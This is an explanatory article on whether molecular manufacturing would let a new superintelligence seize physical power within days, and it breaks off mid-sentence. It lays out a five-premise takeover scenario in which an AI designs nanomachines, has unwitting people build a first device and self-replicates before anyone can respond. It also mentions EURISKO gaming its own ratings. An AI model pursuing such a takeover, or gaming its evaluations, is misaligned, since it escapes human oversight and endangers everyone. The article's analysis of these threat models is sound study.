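# Nanotechnology and AI takeoff: the argument that molecular manufacturing would let a new AI act on the physical world within days

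## Fast thinking and slow physical action

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed technology in which tiny programmed machines would build objects more or less atom by atom, by placing molecules in chosen positions. Nobody has yet built machines that can do this in general. From the 1980s on, some transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits) combined this idea with the prediction that computers would eventually think much better than people. Some of them concluded that the two together could change the world very abruptly. On this view, a new AI might need only days to go from running on a computer to having more physical power than any government.

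A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to that level. A "hard" takeoff takes days or weeks, and a "soft" one takes years or decades. Writers draw the lines in different places. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the forum post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, counts minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. The length matters mostly because it affects what everyone else can do in the meantime. Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to give governments time to react.

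People who expect a fast takeoff usually point to a feedback loop. Designing machines is a kind of thinking, so a machine that was better than people at all kinds of thinking would also be better at designing machines, and its successor would be better still. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits the statistician I. J. Good with the first clear statement of this "intelligence explosion", in 1965. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, granted that the loop might have diminishing returns, since the easiest improvements come first, but they thought a high speed more likely. They argued that by the time somebody writes the right software, there may be more than enough hardware to run many copies of it quickly.

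LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on a forum that hosted much of this debate, puts the end of takeoff at the point where the AI is both superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilization. Superintelligence alone would not give an AI that control, because it would still have to act outside the computers it runs on. The entry lists the wait for real-world feedback as one reason a takeoff might be soft.

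### The physical bottleneck

The physical bottleneck is the limit that experiments, construction and transport set on progress, however fast the thinking is. A simple formula shows how tightly it binds. Let *C* be the time a project's thinking would take at human speed, *s* the factor by which the AI thinks faster, and *A* the time that goes on acting: running experiments, building equipment, waiting for parts. The whole project then takes

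$$T = \frac{C}{s} + A$$

Take a ten-year project that is half thinking and half laboratory work, so that *C* and *A* are five years each.

| Speedup | Thinking time | Acting time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 6 months | 5 years | 5½ years |
| 1,000 | about 2 days | 5 years | 5 years and 2 days |
| 1,000,000 | under 3 minutes | 5 years | 5 years |

If a ten-year project is half thinking and half laboratory work, speeding up the thinking tenfold saves four and a half years. Going from ten times to a million times saves about another six months, and any further speedup saves almost nothing. Amdahl's law sets the same kind of limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of it has to run in sequence. To finish in a week, the AI would also have to shorten the laboratory work about 260-fold, since five years is about 260 weeks. Choosing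 a project with less physical work helps only partly, because even one percent of ten years is more than a month.

The millionfold figure comes from *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book in which the American engineer Eric Drexler brought molecular manufacturing to a wide public. Drexler compared brains with electronics. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, and the experimental switches of the time responded a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under a hundred metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. The smaller ratio sets the limit, so a brainlike electronic device should run about a million times faster than a brain. Drexler called the estimate crude, but its exact size hardly matters here, because the thinking would take almost no time even at a thousandfold speedup.

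The even split between thinking and acting is only an assumption to simplify the arithmetic. Nobody knows the true share for a project that no one has carried out, and past projects are a limited guide. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a forum post that answers Bostrom, calls it "simply absurd" that AI research could go from below human level to far above it in hours or days, because scientific and engineering projects do not run on such timescales. They haven't so far, but people did the thinking in nearly all of them, so the record gives *T* for a speedup of about one. It doesn't show how much of the time went on working out what to do next, or how much would have been left for a mind that never got stuck.

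The technology writer Kevin Kelly disputed *A* directly. On the blog The Technium, Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly argued that no mind, however good, could discover how a cell ages just by thinking about the existing literature, or produce a working fusion reactor in a day from the results of past nuclear experiments. Kelly allowed that simulations can run fast, but somebody still has to check them against the things they simulate, and in the case of cells, slow metabolism limits how fast that can be done. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would, in Kelly's view, learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

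This is a good objection, though the examples are slow for different reasons. Experiments on cells have to wait for processes in the cell, and a trial of an anti-ageing treatment has to wait for the patients to age. A collider is slow to build because people have to dig a tunnel, order magnets and install them. Faster construction would therefore help the physicists a great deal but do little to shorten the ageing trial.

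Drexler recognized this difficulty in 1986 and thought that experiments would slow AI engineers down, "but not so much as one might expect". He argued that engineers need so many experiments today because they work with materials in bulk, whose behavior is hard to predict. No one can say in advance how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, for example, because that depends on tiny cracks, which depend on details of processing. Parts built to exact molecular specifications would behave much more predictably, so designers could calculate much of what they now have to test. The remaining tests would go quickly because assemblers, Drexler's proposed molecule-placing machines, would build apparatus the size of a living cell in minutes and run a million ordinary experiments at once.

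If that is right, *A* is not constant, and a 260-fold cut no longer seems far-fetched. Running a tenth as many experiments, each 26 times faster, would achieve it. But Drexler was describing AI systems that already have nanomachines. An AI without them must design and build its first one with the same laboratories and couriers as everybody else, and Kelly's objection applies in full to that stage. Much of the later dispute is about how long that stage would take.

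### The early transhumanists

Few people took this seriously at first, and their organisations overlapped. Drexler and Christine Peterson, then married, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Two years later Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*, a title they meant as the opposite of entropy, and in 1992 they set up the Extropy Institute. Bostrom thinks the institute's email list may have mattered more than its conferences. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list in the mid-1990s, and the economist Robin Hanson was among its more thoughtful regulars. The Observer (1995) found a group of Extropians crammed into an apartment in Culver City, California, and described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians.

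The third group came later and cared mainly about AI. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Singularity" was the transhumanists' word for the upheaval they expected to follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The group had close ties to the nanotechnology circle. When Foresight opened a news blog in May 2000 to follow progress toward atomically precise manufacturing, the first post announced Yudkowsky's paper on how to build an AI that could rewrite its own code.

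The same few people were interested in both technologies, partly because of temperament, since anyone who hoped to abolish ageing would be interested in whatever looked powerful enough to do it. But there was also an argument that each technology would make the other more useful. A machine that can put atoms anywhere is of little use until someone knows which arrangements are worth making. Foresight expected product design to be perhaps the largest remaining cost once such machines existed, so from its founding it took an interest in AI, hoping for software that could design products thousands of times faster than teams of human engineers. The machines, in turn, would let a fast-thinking AI get past the bottleneck of slow physical action. *Engines of Creation* combines fast design and fast manufacture in its example of a self-repairing spacesuit, about as comfortable as bare skin, which fast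 AI systems "could design in a morning and have built by afternoon".

Bostrom reported in 2005 that transhumanists were divided over whether progress in AI would bring a very abrupt change, and that some thought it probably never would.

### The argument in five premises

Those who did expect one seldom wrote the argument out step by step. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Molecular manufacturing is physically possible. Nature permits machines that build a wide range of objects, copies of themselves included, by placing molecules.
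2. A superintelligence could design such machines with few slow experiments, because it could calculate most of what human engineers have to find out by trial.
3. It could get a first device made with existing equipment, commercial services or people, whether or not those people knew what they were making.
4. Self-copying would bring that device to large scale in hours or days.
5. Nobody could respond in time.

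If all five hold, the first superintelligence would gain overwhelming physical power almost at once.

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), a strategy document for the institute, is an early text that relies on nearly all of this. Yudkowsky proposed keeping a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope (which can image and move single atoms), a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligent AI with this equipment to reach full molecular manufacturing in a couple of days, with a minimum of a couple of hours and a maximum of a couple of weeks. The assemblers would then quietly spread and copy themselves until there were enough to disable the world's nuclear weapons, probably a few hours later. Yudkowsky acknowledged not being a nanotechnology expert and possibly being "totally off base". The document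 gives no calculation to support the estimate of a couple of days.

Yudkowsky meant this as good news. The AI in the plan was benevolent, and speed mattered because about 150,000 people die every day. But none of the five premises depends on the AI's goals, so they apply equally to an AI that would cause a catastrophe.

Premise 1 is a claim about what is physically possible, and settling it would not settle premise 2. Bostrom made this point about Drexler's proposals, noting that even if molecular nanotechnology is possible, we still have to ask how difficult it is to develop and how long that would take. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are claims about time. They divide *A* into the time needed to run experiments, to make the first device, and to go from one device to very many. These stages happen one after another, so a single slow one is enough to delay the whole process. An AI that needed no experiments,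 and whose machines doubled every hour, would still miss a one-week deadline if the first batch of parts took a month to arrive.

The five premises aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities is likely to give too low a figure for the conclusion. At 80 percent each, for example, the product is about 33 percent. But an AI clever enough to design a molecular machine almost without experiments is probably also clever enough to find someone to build it, so anyone who becomes more confident in either premise 2 or premise 3 should generally become more confident in the other.

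Premise 5 depends on the three before it. Whether anyone could respond depends on how long the AI needs and how much of its work people can see. If the experiments took two years instead of two days, that would still be extremely fast by the standards of any past technology, but the AI would have to keep a laboratory supplied and staffed for that long without raising suspicion.

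## Molecular manufacturing and self-copying assemblers

The expectation that one tiny machine could turn into tonnes of machinery within days comes from a short calculation in *Engines of Creation*. The machine is an assembler, which the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), describes as a proposed device that would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place. Scientists disagree about whether anyone could build the kind of assembler Drexler had in mind.

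Drexler worked out the physics in a much more technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). It grew out of Drexler's 1991 MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky advised. The first part of *Nanosystems* covers how much very small machines would shake, how often they would put a molecule in the wrong place, and how much heat they would give off. The second part describes bearings, gears, motors, mechanical computers and a whole factory. Only the last two chapters deal with how engineers might develop such machines from existing chemistry. In a 1995 paper, Drexler said explicitly that studies like this examine what physical law allows and cannot predict when anyone will build it.

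### Chemistry by position

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid and letting them collide. Some collisions happen at the right angle and with enough energy to form the bond the chemist wants, while others form the wrong bond or none. The losses build up over a long synthesis. Chemists generally consider 90 percent a high yield for one step, but Drexler pointed out that 200 such steps would turn a tonne of ingredients into less than a thousandth of a gram of product.

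Mechanosynthesis means forming chemical bonds by mechanically pressing or placing molecules together. A machine would hold a reactive molecule against one chosen spot and keep it away from all the others. If a large molecule has many similar bonds, a chemist needs an elaborate strategy to change just one of them, but a machine could select it by location. The nearest thing in nature is the ribosome, the part of a cell that links amino acids into a protein in the order given by a coded strand. Freitas and Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a survey of machines that copy themselves, that an assembler would work similarly but could form several kinds of bond and would control the position and angle of each new piece in three dimensions.

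People often describe molecular manufacturing as building "atom by atom", which is a little misleading. Drexler insisted in 2003 that the proposal had always been to position reactive molecules, with the aim of controlling where each atom ends up. The 1986 text is less precise and describes machines "able to grasp and position individual atoms".

Heat is the main source of mistakes, because everything at room temperature vibrates and the tip of an arm would wobble. Drexler's 1995 paper gives the average squared wobble as

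$$\sigma^2 = \frac{kT}{k_s}$$

where *T* is the temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *k*ₛ is the stiffness of the arm, meaning the force it takes to push the tip a given distance. The wobble follows a bell curve. If the chance of a reaction depends only on where the tip is, then the chance of bonding at a neighbouring site a distance *d* away, compared with the intended one, is about

$$e^{-k_s d^2/2kT}$$

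Neighbouring sites on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). For an arm with a stiffness of 5 newtons per metre at room temperature, the exponent is about −38, which gives less than one error in 10¹⁶ placements. Drexler gives a more cautious figure of one in 10¹⁵. Because stiffness is in the exponent, an arm half as stiff would make a mistake about once in 150 million placements.

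This is why the usual proposed building material is diamondoid, a stiff, strongly bonded material resembling diamond. A cube of diamond one nanometre across has a stiffness of about 500 newtons per metre, a hundred times the calculated requirement. *What is a Nanofactory?* also counts carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and sapphire as diamondoid. It is an introduction by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers that Freitas and Merkle started. The raw material could be as simple as natural gas, propane or acetylene.

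The formula covers only misplacement caused by vibration. Even when the tip is in the right place, whether the intended reaction happens depends on the chemistry of each tool.

### The arm, the tape and the feedstock

The assembler that Drexler sketched in 1986 looks like a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. It contains a million atoms in as many as ten thousand moving parts. Behind the box is a tape, a long molecule with bumps that encode instructions like the holes in punched paper. A device reads the bumps and moves the arm or changes its tool accordingly. Conveyors bring fuel for the motors and small groups of atoms to build with. The arm presses each group against the unfinished object, a reaction bonds it there, and the tape moves on.

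By 1992 the arm had grown to about 4 million atoms. According to Freitas and Merkle, it was 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, and had 49 parts, not counting its base. In Drexler's 1991 account of such an arm, which they also quote, each tool is like a stapler with a single staple and arrives loaded with a few atoms. The arm presses against the workpiece, and the atoms transfer to it. The empty tool then goes back down a tube inside the arm while a fresh one comes up. The cycle takes about a millionth of a second.

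That sounds impossibly fast for a robot arm, but small things can move back and forth very quickly. An insect's wing is about a thousand times shorter than a human arm and can beat about a thousand times as often. Drexler derives the rule by halving the length of an arm while keeping the stress in its material the same. The shorter arm has half as much mass for each unit of cross-section, so the same stress accelerates its tip twice as hard, and the tip has only half as far to go. Since the time for a movement varies as the square root of distance over acceleration, the new time is

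$$\sqrt{\frac{1/2}{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

of the old one. An assembler arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so it could move about fifty million times as fast. For such an arm, a million movements a second is leisurely, like a person moving an arm about once a minute. Some enzymes (the proteins that speed up reactions in cells) already process almost a million molecules a second, even though each molecule has to drift into place by itself.

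Drexler's claims about assemblers are strongest for stiff solids, and he never claimed that assemblers could build everything. Some objects might be stable when finished but fall apart at every stage of construction, and soft materials such as gels are hard to build up piece by piece.

### Thirty-six copies or 68 billion

A replicator is a machine system that can build a working copy of itself from supplied materials, energy and instructions. Drexler took living cells as proof that molecular replicators are possible in general. A replicator made with ordinary engineering would have to manufacture every kind of part it contains, including computer chips, and would probably be enormous. A molecular replicator has an advantage because its smallest parts are atoms, which come ready-made.

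Drexler's replicator has several arms of about a million atoms each. Its tape readers and chemical processors might be about as complicated, and a simple mechanical computer adds roughly 100 million atoms. The total is under 150 million, which Drexler raised to a billion to leave a wide margin. If the system places a million atoms a second, copying itself takes

$$\frac{10^9\ \text{atoms}}{10^6\ \text{atoms per second}} = 1{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

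or about 17 minutes. A bacterium takes about as long under good conditions.

An assembler that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself would make 36 copies in ten hours if it worked alone. If every copy also started building as soon as it was complete, the number of assemblers would double every 1,000 seconds and reach 2³⁶, or over 68 billion, in the same time.

68 billion of these machines would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams, assuming they are mostly carbon. But their total mass would reach a kilogram about fifteen and a half hours after the first machine started copying itself, and a tonne after about eighteen. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before".

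With growth like this, the starting number of machines hardly matters. Beginning with a thousand instead of one saves only ten doublings, or less than three hours. The copying time matters far more. If each copy took a day instead of 17 minutes, getting from one machine to a tonne of them would take more than two months.

The calculation counts the movements of the arm and leaves out nearly everything else. For example, the replicator also has to copy its instruction tape, which Drexler acknowledged might outweigh the rest of the machine if the coding is clumsy. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), Chris Phoenix, then research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, allowed up to 50 bytes of instructions for placing one atom. That is 400 bits, so a tape that stored each bit in a single atom would contain 400 times as many atoms as the object it described. Repetitive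 designs need far fewer instructions, since the tape can give a pattern once for the machine to repeat. Another solution is to omit the tape and broadcast instructions to all the assemblers at once, for example as sound pulses or electrical signals.

Materials also have to arrive at an ever-increasing rate. Each doubling uses about as much feedstock as all the earlier ones combined, and machines in the middle of a growing mass would get none unless something carried it in to them.

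Phoenix estimated that mechanosynthesis and its control would use about 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product, a deliberately cautious figure for a different design. If it applied to Drexler's replicators, a kilogram of them making another kilogram in 1,000 seconds would use 500 kilowatts, and a tonne would use 500 megawatts, as much as a sizeable power station produces. Nearly all of this energy would become heat, enough per kilogram of product to raise roughly 1.5 tonnes of water from room temperature to boiling. Milligrams of replicators in a large tank might therefore double every 17 minutes, but fuel and cooling would probably limit their growth well before they reached a tonne.

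### Building large objects

A single assembler would be too slow to make anything a person could pick up. Phoenix notes that at a million atoms a second, it would need more than a billion years to build one gram. Large objects therefore require vast numbers of assemblers, which self-copying is meant to provide, but the assemblers would also need some way of working together.

Drexler first considered a flat sheet of arms that builds a solid slab layer by layer. Each arm covers a patch of 100 atoms by 100 atoms, so it places 10,000 atoms per layer. At a million atoms a second, the sheet finishes a hundred layers a second. At that rate, the slab thickens by only the thickness of a sheet of paper in an hour, and a slab a metre thick would take over a year. Adding more arms would make the slab wider but wouldn't make it thicken any faster.

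Faster arms would help, but they give off more heat. To build a metre in a day, the arms would have to work more than 400 times as fast, and Drexler estimated that the heat from one square metre could cook hundreds of steaks at once and might "fry the machinery". Phoenix's energy figure suggests much more heat, about 20 megawatts to make a solid cubic metre of diamond (about 3.5 tonnes) in a day.

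Drexler proposed getting around this by making small parts in many places at once and then joining them. Builders who glued a house together from single grains of sand would take decades to finish the walls. The walls would go up quickly if machines in a factory first glued the grains into bricks, working on many bricks at the same time. Most of the heat comes from making the bricks, which happens in the factory, where engineers can spread the work out and cool it.

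*Engines of Creation* also describes assemblers that work throughout the inside of an object as they build it. In its example, a large rocket engine grows in a steel vat. Assemblers in a milky fluid attach themselves to a "seed" that contains the plans, and over a few hours they form a scaffold in the shape of the engine. The vat then fills with a fluid that flows through tiny channels in the scaffold, bringing fuel and raw materials and removing heat. The engine is finished in less than a day and weighs over 90 percent less than a metal one.

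Later designs mostly followed the brick method, under the name convergent assembly. Freitas and Merkle work through a version in which each stage joins eight blocks into one block twice as wide. Going from one nanometre to one metre takes about 30 stages, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. If the smallest stage needs a ten-millionth of a second for its work, and the time doubles with the size, the last stage takes

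$$2^{30} \times 10^{-7}\ \text{s} \approx 100\ \text{seconds}$$

The smaller stages can keep up. A machine that makes half-metre blocks takes 50 seconds for each, so four of them can supply the eight blocks that the last stage needs every 100 seconds. The same ratio holds at each smaller stage. The first metre-sized product would come out after about 200 seconds, and another would follow every 100 seconds.

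Like the replication calculation, this estimate covers only the time the movements take. If the products were solid diamond, the factory would give off more than 17 gigawatts of heat at Phoenix's figure for energy use, roughly what 17 large nuclear reactors generate. Real products would be mostly hollow, or the factory would have to run far more slowly.

Running slowly greatly reduces friction. In the 1995 paper, Drexler imagined 100 kilograms of arms, each a ten-thousandth of a millimetre long. At full speed they could handle ten thousand tonnes of parts a second, but they would lose 100 megawatts to friction. At a thousandth of that speed, they would still handle ten tonnes a second and lose only 100 watts, because this kind of friction loss falls with the square of the speed. Drexler noted that the figures leave out transport, power supply, cooling and control.

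Slower movement does little to reduce the energy that the chemical reactions release. Phoenix estimated this energy at about a tenth of the 140 kilowatt-hours and thought that very stiff machinery might recover some of it.

### From free-moving assemblers to nanofactories

The main design in *Nanosystems* is a nanofactory, an enclosed system in which molecular machines stay fixed in place. Freitas and Merkle describe it as weighing about one kilogram and able to make about a kilogram of product an hour. It takes in a solution of small organic molecules and sorts them. Devices called mills, which work like tiny production lines, then press the molecules together into blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. Robot arms of increasing size join the blocks into an object about 20 centimetres wide. The whole process has ten stages, and the larger machines work more slowly than the smaller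 ones.

None of the machines inside the factory can copy itself, but together they might be able to make all the parts of another factory. The factory as a whole would then be a replicator that could copy itself in about an hour.

Drexler explained in 2006 that further study had shown small free-moving replicators to be needlessly complex and inefficient. The 1986 atom count suggests why. About 100 million of the replicator's 150 million atoms belong to its computer, and each arm has only about a million. Most of the material in a swarm of these machines would therefore go into copies of the same computer. In a factory, thousands of arms can share one computer and a common supply of power and purified feedstock. A machine that stays in one place can also specialise. A station in a mill repeats one operation and needs no instructions for anything else.

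Drexler had another reason to welcome the change. Films, novels and games had turned the assemblers he described in 1986 into bug-like "nanobots" that would run amok and eat the world, and he complained of getting the blame. But *Nanosystems* came out in 1992, well before that controversy peaked, so the engineering reasons probably came first.

The break wasn't complete, since the 1986 book already mentioned replicators that would look like factories shrunk to the size of a cell, and *Nanosystems* still includes a very small assembler among the possible steps towards a factory. Freitas and Merkle give this assembler about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and report that it could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. If each atom takes about one operation, roughly one copy in five would contain an error. That is acceptable for a tiny device, because faulty copies can be discarded.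 But a kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and a factory on that scale needs either far more accurate machines or much more spare equipment.

Phoenix tried to work out the engineering needed to get from the first working device to a useful factory. The design assumes a working fabricator, a box 200 nanometres across that can make a block of its own size in about three hours. Trillions of production modules, each with thousands of fabricators and a computer, feed their blocks into larger and larger assembly stages. The complete factory is about a metre wide, weighs less than ten kilograms and makes four kilograms of product every three hours. It gives off about 200 kilowatts of heat and needs up to two litres of icy coolant a second.

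| Design | What copies itself | Copying time |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, free-moving replicator (1986) | A billion atoms | About 17 minutes |
| *Nanosystems*, desktop factory (1992) | About 1 kg | About 1 hour |
| Phoenix, primitive nanofactory (2003) | Just over 9 kg | 9 to 12 hours |
| Freitas and Merkle, convergent assembly example (2004) | A factory of 16 cubic metres | About half an hour |

These times are all theoretical and depend heavily on how fast each author assumed the smallest machines would work. Phoenix's fabricator would place about 130,000 atoms a second, compared with a million for Drexler's assembler.

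Phoenix also estimated that growing from one fabricator to a full-sized factory would take about 56 doublings and a minimum of about 40 days. Drexler's replicator would complete 56 doublings in under sixteen hours. Most of the difference comes from the three-hour cycle and from the weight of everything else the factory has to make, such as walls, computers and spare parts, which means most doublings take at least five cycles. The 40 days assume that every design works the first time, with no pauses for testing or repair.

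Growth in a nanofactory is still exponential, but a realistic doubling time may be closer to half a day than to a quarter of an hour. The factory also has to stay connected to electricity, cooling and feedstock, and at 200 kilowatts it would need several times the power an ordinary house connection supplies. Running it more slowly would use less power but also slow its growth. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* appeared eight years after *Nanosystems*, but it still describes assemblers that quietly spread and copy themselves, as the older free-moving kind would.

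### Other things called nanotechnology

Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s as a name for machinery based on assemblers. Many researchers were already studying large molecules, thin coatings and fine particles, and, in Drexler's account, interest in their work multiplied when they called it nanotechnology too. In 2001 the United States launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multi-billion-dollar programme that mostly funded this broader research. Drexler complained that the organisers had deliberately excluded assemblers, and he began to call the original goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion.

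Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, counts a technology as molecular manufacturing only if it can be programmed to make objects large enough to see. By that test, carbon nanotubes, DNA origami and scanning tunnelling microscopes are nanotechnology but not molecular manufacturing, though each has something in common with it. Carbon nanotubes are diamondoid, but they have a simple repeating structure, and a process that makes them can't make an arbitrary machine. DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold into a designed shape, comes closer. By 2006 researchers could design and make a structure of a million atoms in a single working day, though the material is much less stiff than diamond. In 1989 researchers used a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell "IBM" in 35 xenon atoms, but it moved the atoms one at a time, and the result was not a stable structure of any practical use.

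Progress in the broader field is therefore weak evidence that an AI could soon have a nanofactory. The Nanofactory Collaboration lists four capabilities that engineers would still have to develop: building diamondoid by mechanosynthesis, assembling the parts under programmed control, doing this on millions of production lines at once, and designing the machines. The group concentrated on the first. In 2025, thirty-three years after *Nanosystems*, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing published what the group calls the first known attempt to describe a comprehensive experimental route to a working nanofactory.

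## AI as the engineer of molecular machines

Designing the machines is one of the four capabilities on the Nanofactory Collaboration's list, and in 1986 Drexler expected computers to do most of that work. *Engines of Creation* forecasts AI and assemblers together. Software would help people design molecular machines, which would then build far faster computers for the software to run on.

### Design-ahead

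Drexler thought assemblers would change things suddenly even if only people designed what they built, because engineers could do what he called design-ahead, working out how to build something before the tools to build it exist. Leonardo da Vinci could sketch machines that no workshop of his time could make, because people already understood gears and levers. He could not have designed a radio, since nobody understood electricity. Drexler argued that engineers are well placed to design molecular machines early because scientists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter and computers can model parts that nobody can yet make.

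By the time assemblers seemed close, companies and governments would have the design software and a strong reason to use it. They could finish designing better assemblers, and products to make with them, before the first assembler worked. Years of design could then "erupt into hardware with unprecedented suddenness". In the formula *T* = *C*/*s* + *A*, design-ahead moves much of the thinking time *C* to before the breakthrough, leaving mainly *A* afterwards.

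Untested designs often fail. Drexler answered that engineers could leave wide margins for error and prepare alternatives, so that many systems would work the first time anyone built them. Rounding the replicator's atom count up from 150 million to a billion is one such margin. It protects the design if a quantity turns out several times larger than expected, but it wouldn't help if a tool tip formed an unforeseen bond.

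*Nanosystems* and Phoenix's nanofactory are examples of design-ahead. Freitas and Merkle thought such designs could also bring the first assembler sooner. Engineers could start from a finished design, identify the minimum tools needed to make it, and keep working backwards until they reached something a laboratory could build today. They would then at least know which experiments to do.

### Automated engineering

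In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler separates technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds. A machine needs social AI to pass the Turing test, in which it has to seem human in a typed conversation, but it could design a motor with technical AI alone. Drexler did not expect the design software to resemble a person, and he thought an advanced automated engineer might be easier to build than a machine that could pass the Turing test.

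Some of this already existed in 1986. Chip designers, who had once spent months laying out a circuit, could often give the job to a "silicon compiler", a program that turned a description of what the chip should do into a detailed design. But these programs did not learn from one job to the next. Drexler was more impressed by EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat and others at Stanford had written to apply rules of thumb and to invent and rate new ones.

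In 1981 Lenat entered EURISKO in the national tournament of Traveller TCS, a futuristic naval war game with two hundred pages of rules. At night the program designed fleets, tested them in simulated battles and drew lessons from the results. In the morning Lenat threw out the poor designs and helped the program along. Lenat won the tournament with the resulting fleet, which the other players had laughed at. Lenat won again in 1982 under different rules, and withdrew in 1983 after the sponsors threatened to cancel the competition if EURISKO won a third time. Lenat claimed about 60 percent of the credit and gave the program the rest.

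This is evidence that a program can find good designs that people miss, but the game was an unusually favourable case. The simulator could apply the same rules as the tournament, so a fleet that won in simulation had a good chance of winning the tournament. A molecular simulator only approximates how molecules behave. The program also needed supervision. One of its own rules reached the highest possible rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers of every valuable conjecture, and Lenat had to add other rules to remove ones like it.

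Drexler expected later programs to help human engineers at first and eventually to surpass them. Automated engineering would bring the assembler breakthrough sooner. It would also make the jump afterwards larger, because more designs would be ready.

### A year of design every ten seconds

The millionfold speedup would come after the breakthrough. Drexler estimated that assemblers could fit a structure like the brain into less than a cubic centimetre, and that it could run more than ten million times as fast as a brain if heat were no problem. To be conservative, *Engines of Creation* describes a larger machine that runs a million times as fast as a brain and gives off a million times as much heat. The machine is a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, cooled by high-pressure water flowing through tiny channels. It uses 15 megawatts and heats three tons of water a minute to boiling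 point. These figures are consistent, since 15 megawatts would warm that much water by roughly 70 degrees Celsius.

According to Drexler, this machine would do as much design work every ten seconds as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days. Ten seconds at a million times human speed is

$$10\ \text{s} \times 10^6 = 10^7\ \text{s} \approx 2{,}800\ \text{hours}$$

and 365 eight-hour days come to 2,920 hours. The electricity would cost about a dollar at 1986 prices, compared with tens of thousands of dollars for the engineer. In an hour, the machine would do about 360 years of work.

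Drexler then imagined teams of such machines. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had remarked that if one human-level mind fits in a metal skull, ten thousand cooperating minds fit in a building. Drexler added that a large power plant could run each of them at ten thousand times human speed. If a mind at normal speed uses 15 watts, they would need 1.5 gigawatts, which is about the output of a large power plant.

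Speed alone may matter less than these figures suggest. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called a human-level mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog thinking for a thousand years would reach any human insight. He thought a mind of a better kind would matter much more. Speed should still help a great deal with the narrower job of designing machines, because people can already design them and mostly lack the time to explore alternatives.

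A more basic limitation in this argument is that assemblers have to build the sapphire block, so it could design the second and every later generation of molecular machines but couldn't help with the first.

### Fewer experiments, and faster ones

Drexler responded to the physical bottleneck by arguing that exact molecular parts would need fewer tests than bulk materials. Safety margins would cover much of the remaining uncertainty. Designers would experiment only when it was quicker or cheaper than calculation or, more rarely, when they lacked some basic knowledge.

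Assemblers would speed up the remaining tests by running a million at once. They would also make the apparatus on the spot, saving the time human researchers spend ordering special parts and waiting for them.

Running experiments side by side may seem of little use when each depends on the result of the one before. But suppose a problem takes twenty yes-or-no experiments in a row, and each answer decides which experiment comes next. Counting every branch, there are only

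$$2^{20} - 1 \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

experiments that the researcher could possibly need. A laboratory that can run a million at once could do all of them together and finish in the time of one. Somebody would have to plan them all beforehand, which is hopeless for people. If each plan took a person a day, however, an AI working a million times faster could finish the planning in a day. Drexler's argument is therefore better than it first looks, although it doesn't help with slow processes such as Kelly's example of ageing cells.

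Without assemblers, an AI could still leave safety margins in its designs from the start. It would also have some exact parts to work with, since chemists can already make vast numbers of identical molecules, although Drexler was thinking of parts made by assemblers. But the faster testing requires assemblers, so it couldn't help anyone make the first one.

In a 1992 passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler wrote that molecular manufacturing "cannot be achieved in a few steps or a few years", because engineers must first develop each technology in the chain. Merkle compared the process to climbing a high mountain by way of several base camps. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle thought that one to two decades was plausible for a first assembler, and they reported that most estimates ran from one to four decades. These estimates are for human engineers. A fast AI would eliminate the time they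 spend thinking, but it would still have to build each technology before it could start on the next.

*Engines of Creation* avoids this problem by having people supply the assemblers. Drexler expected that some AI systems would eventually combine great technical ability with the social ability to understand human wishes. He called such a system a "genie machine" if it was put in charge of energy, materials and assemblers, and wrote that "What you ask for, it will produce". He thought that both Arabian legend and common sense were reasons to take the dangers very seriously. The genie machine can act at once because it already has what it needs, whereas the AI in *The Plan to Singularity* starts with a basement laboratory and has to make the assemblers itself.

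### Nanocomputers as hardware for AI

Nanotechnology could also help AI, and here the case came down largely to counting operations. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, estimated how much computing a brain does from the energy it uses. Sending a nerve impulse one millimetre takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. If the brain spends about 10 watts on this, it can manage at most

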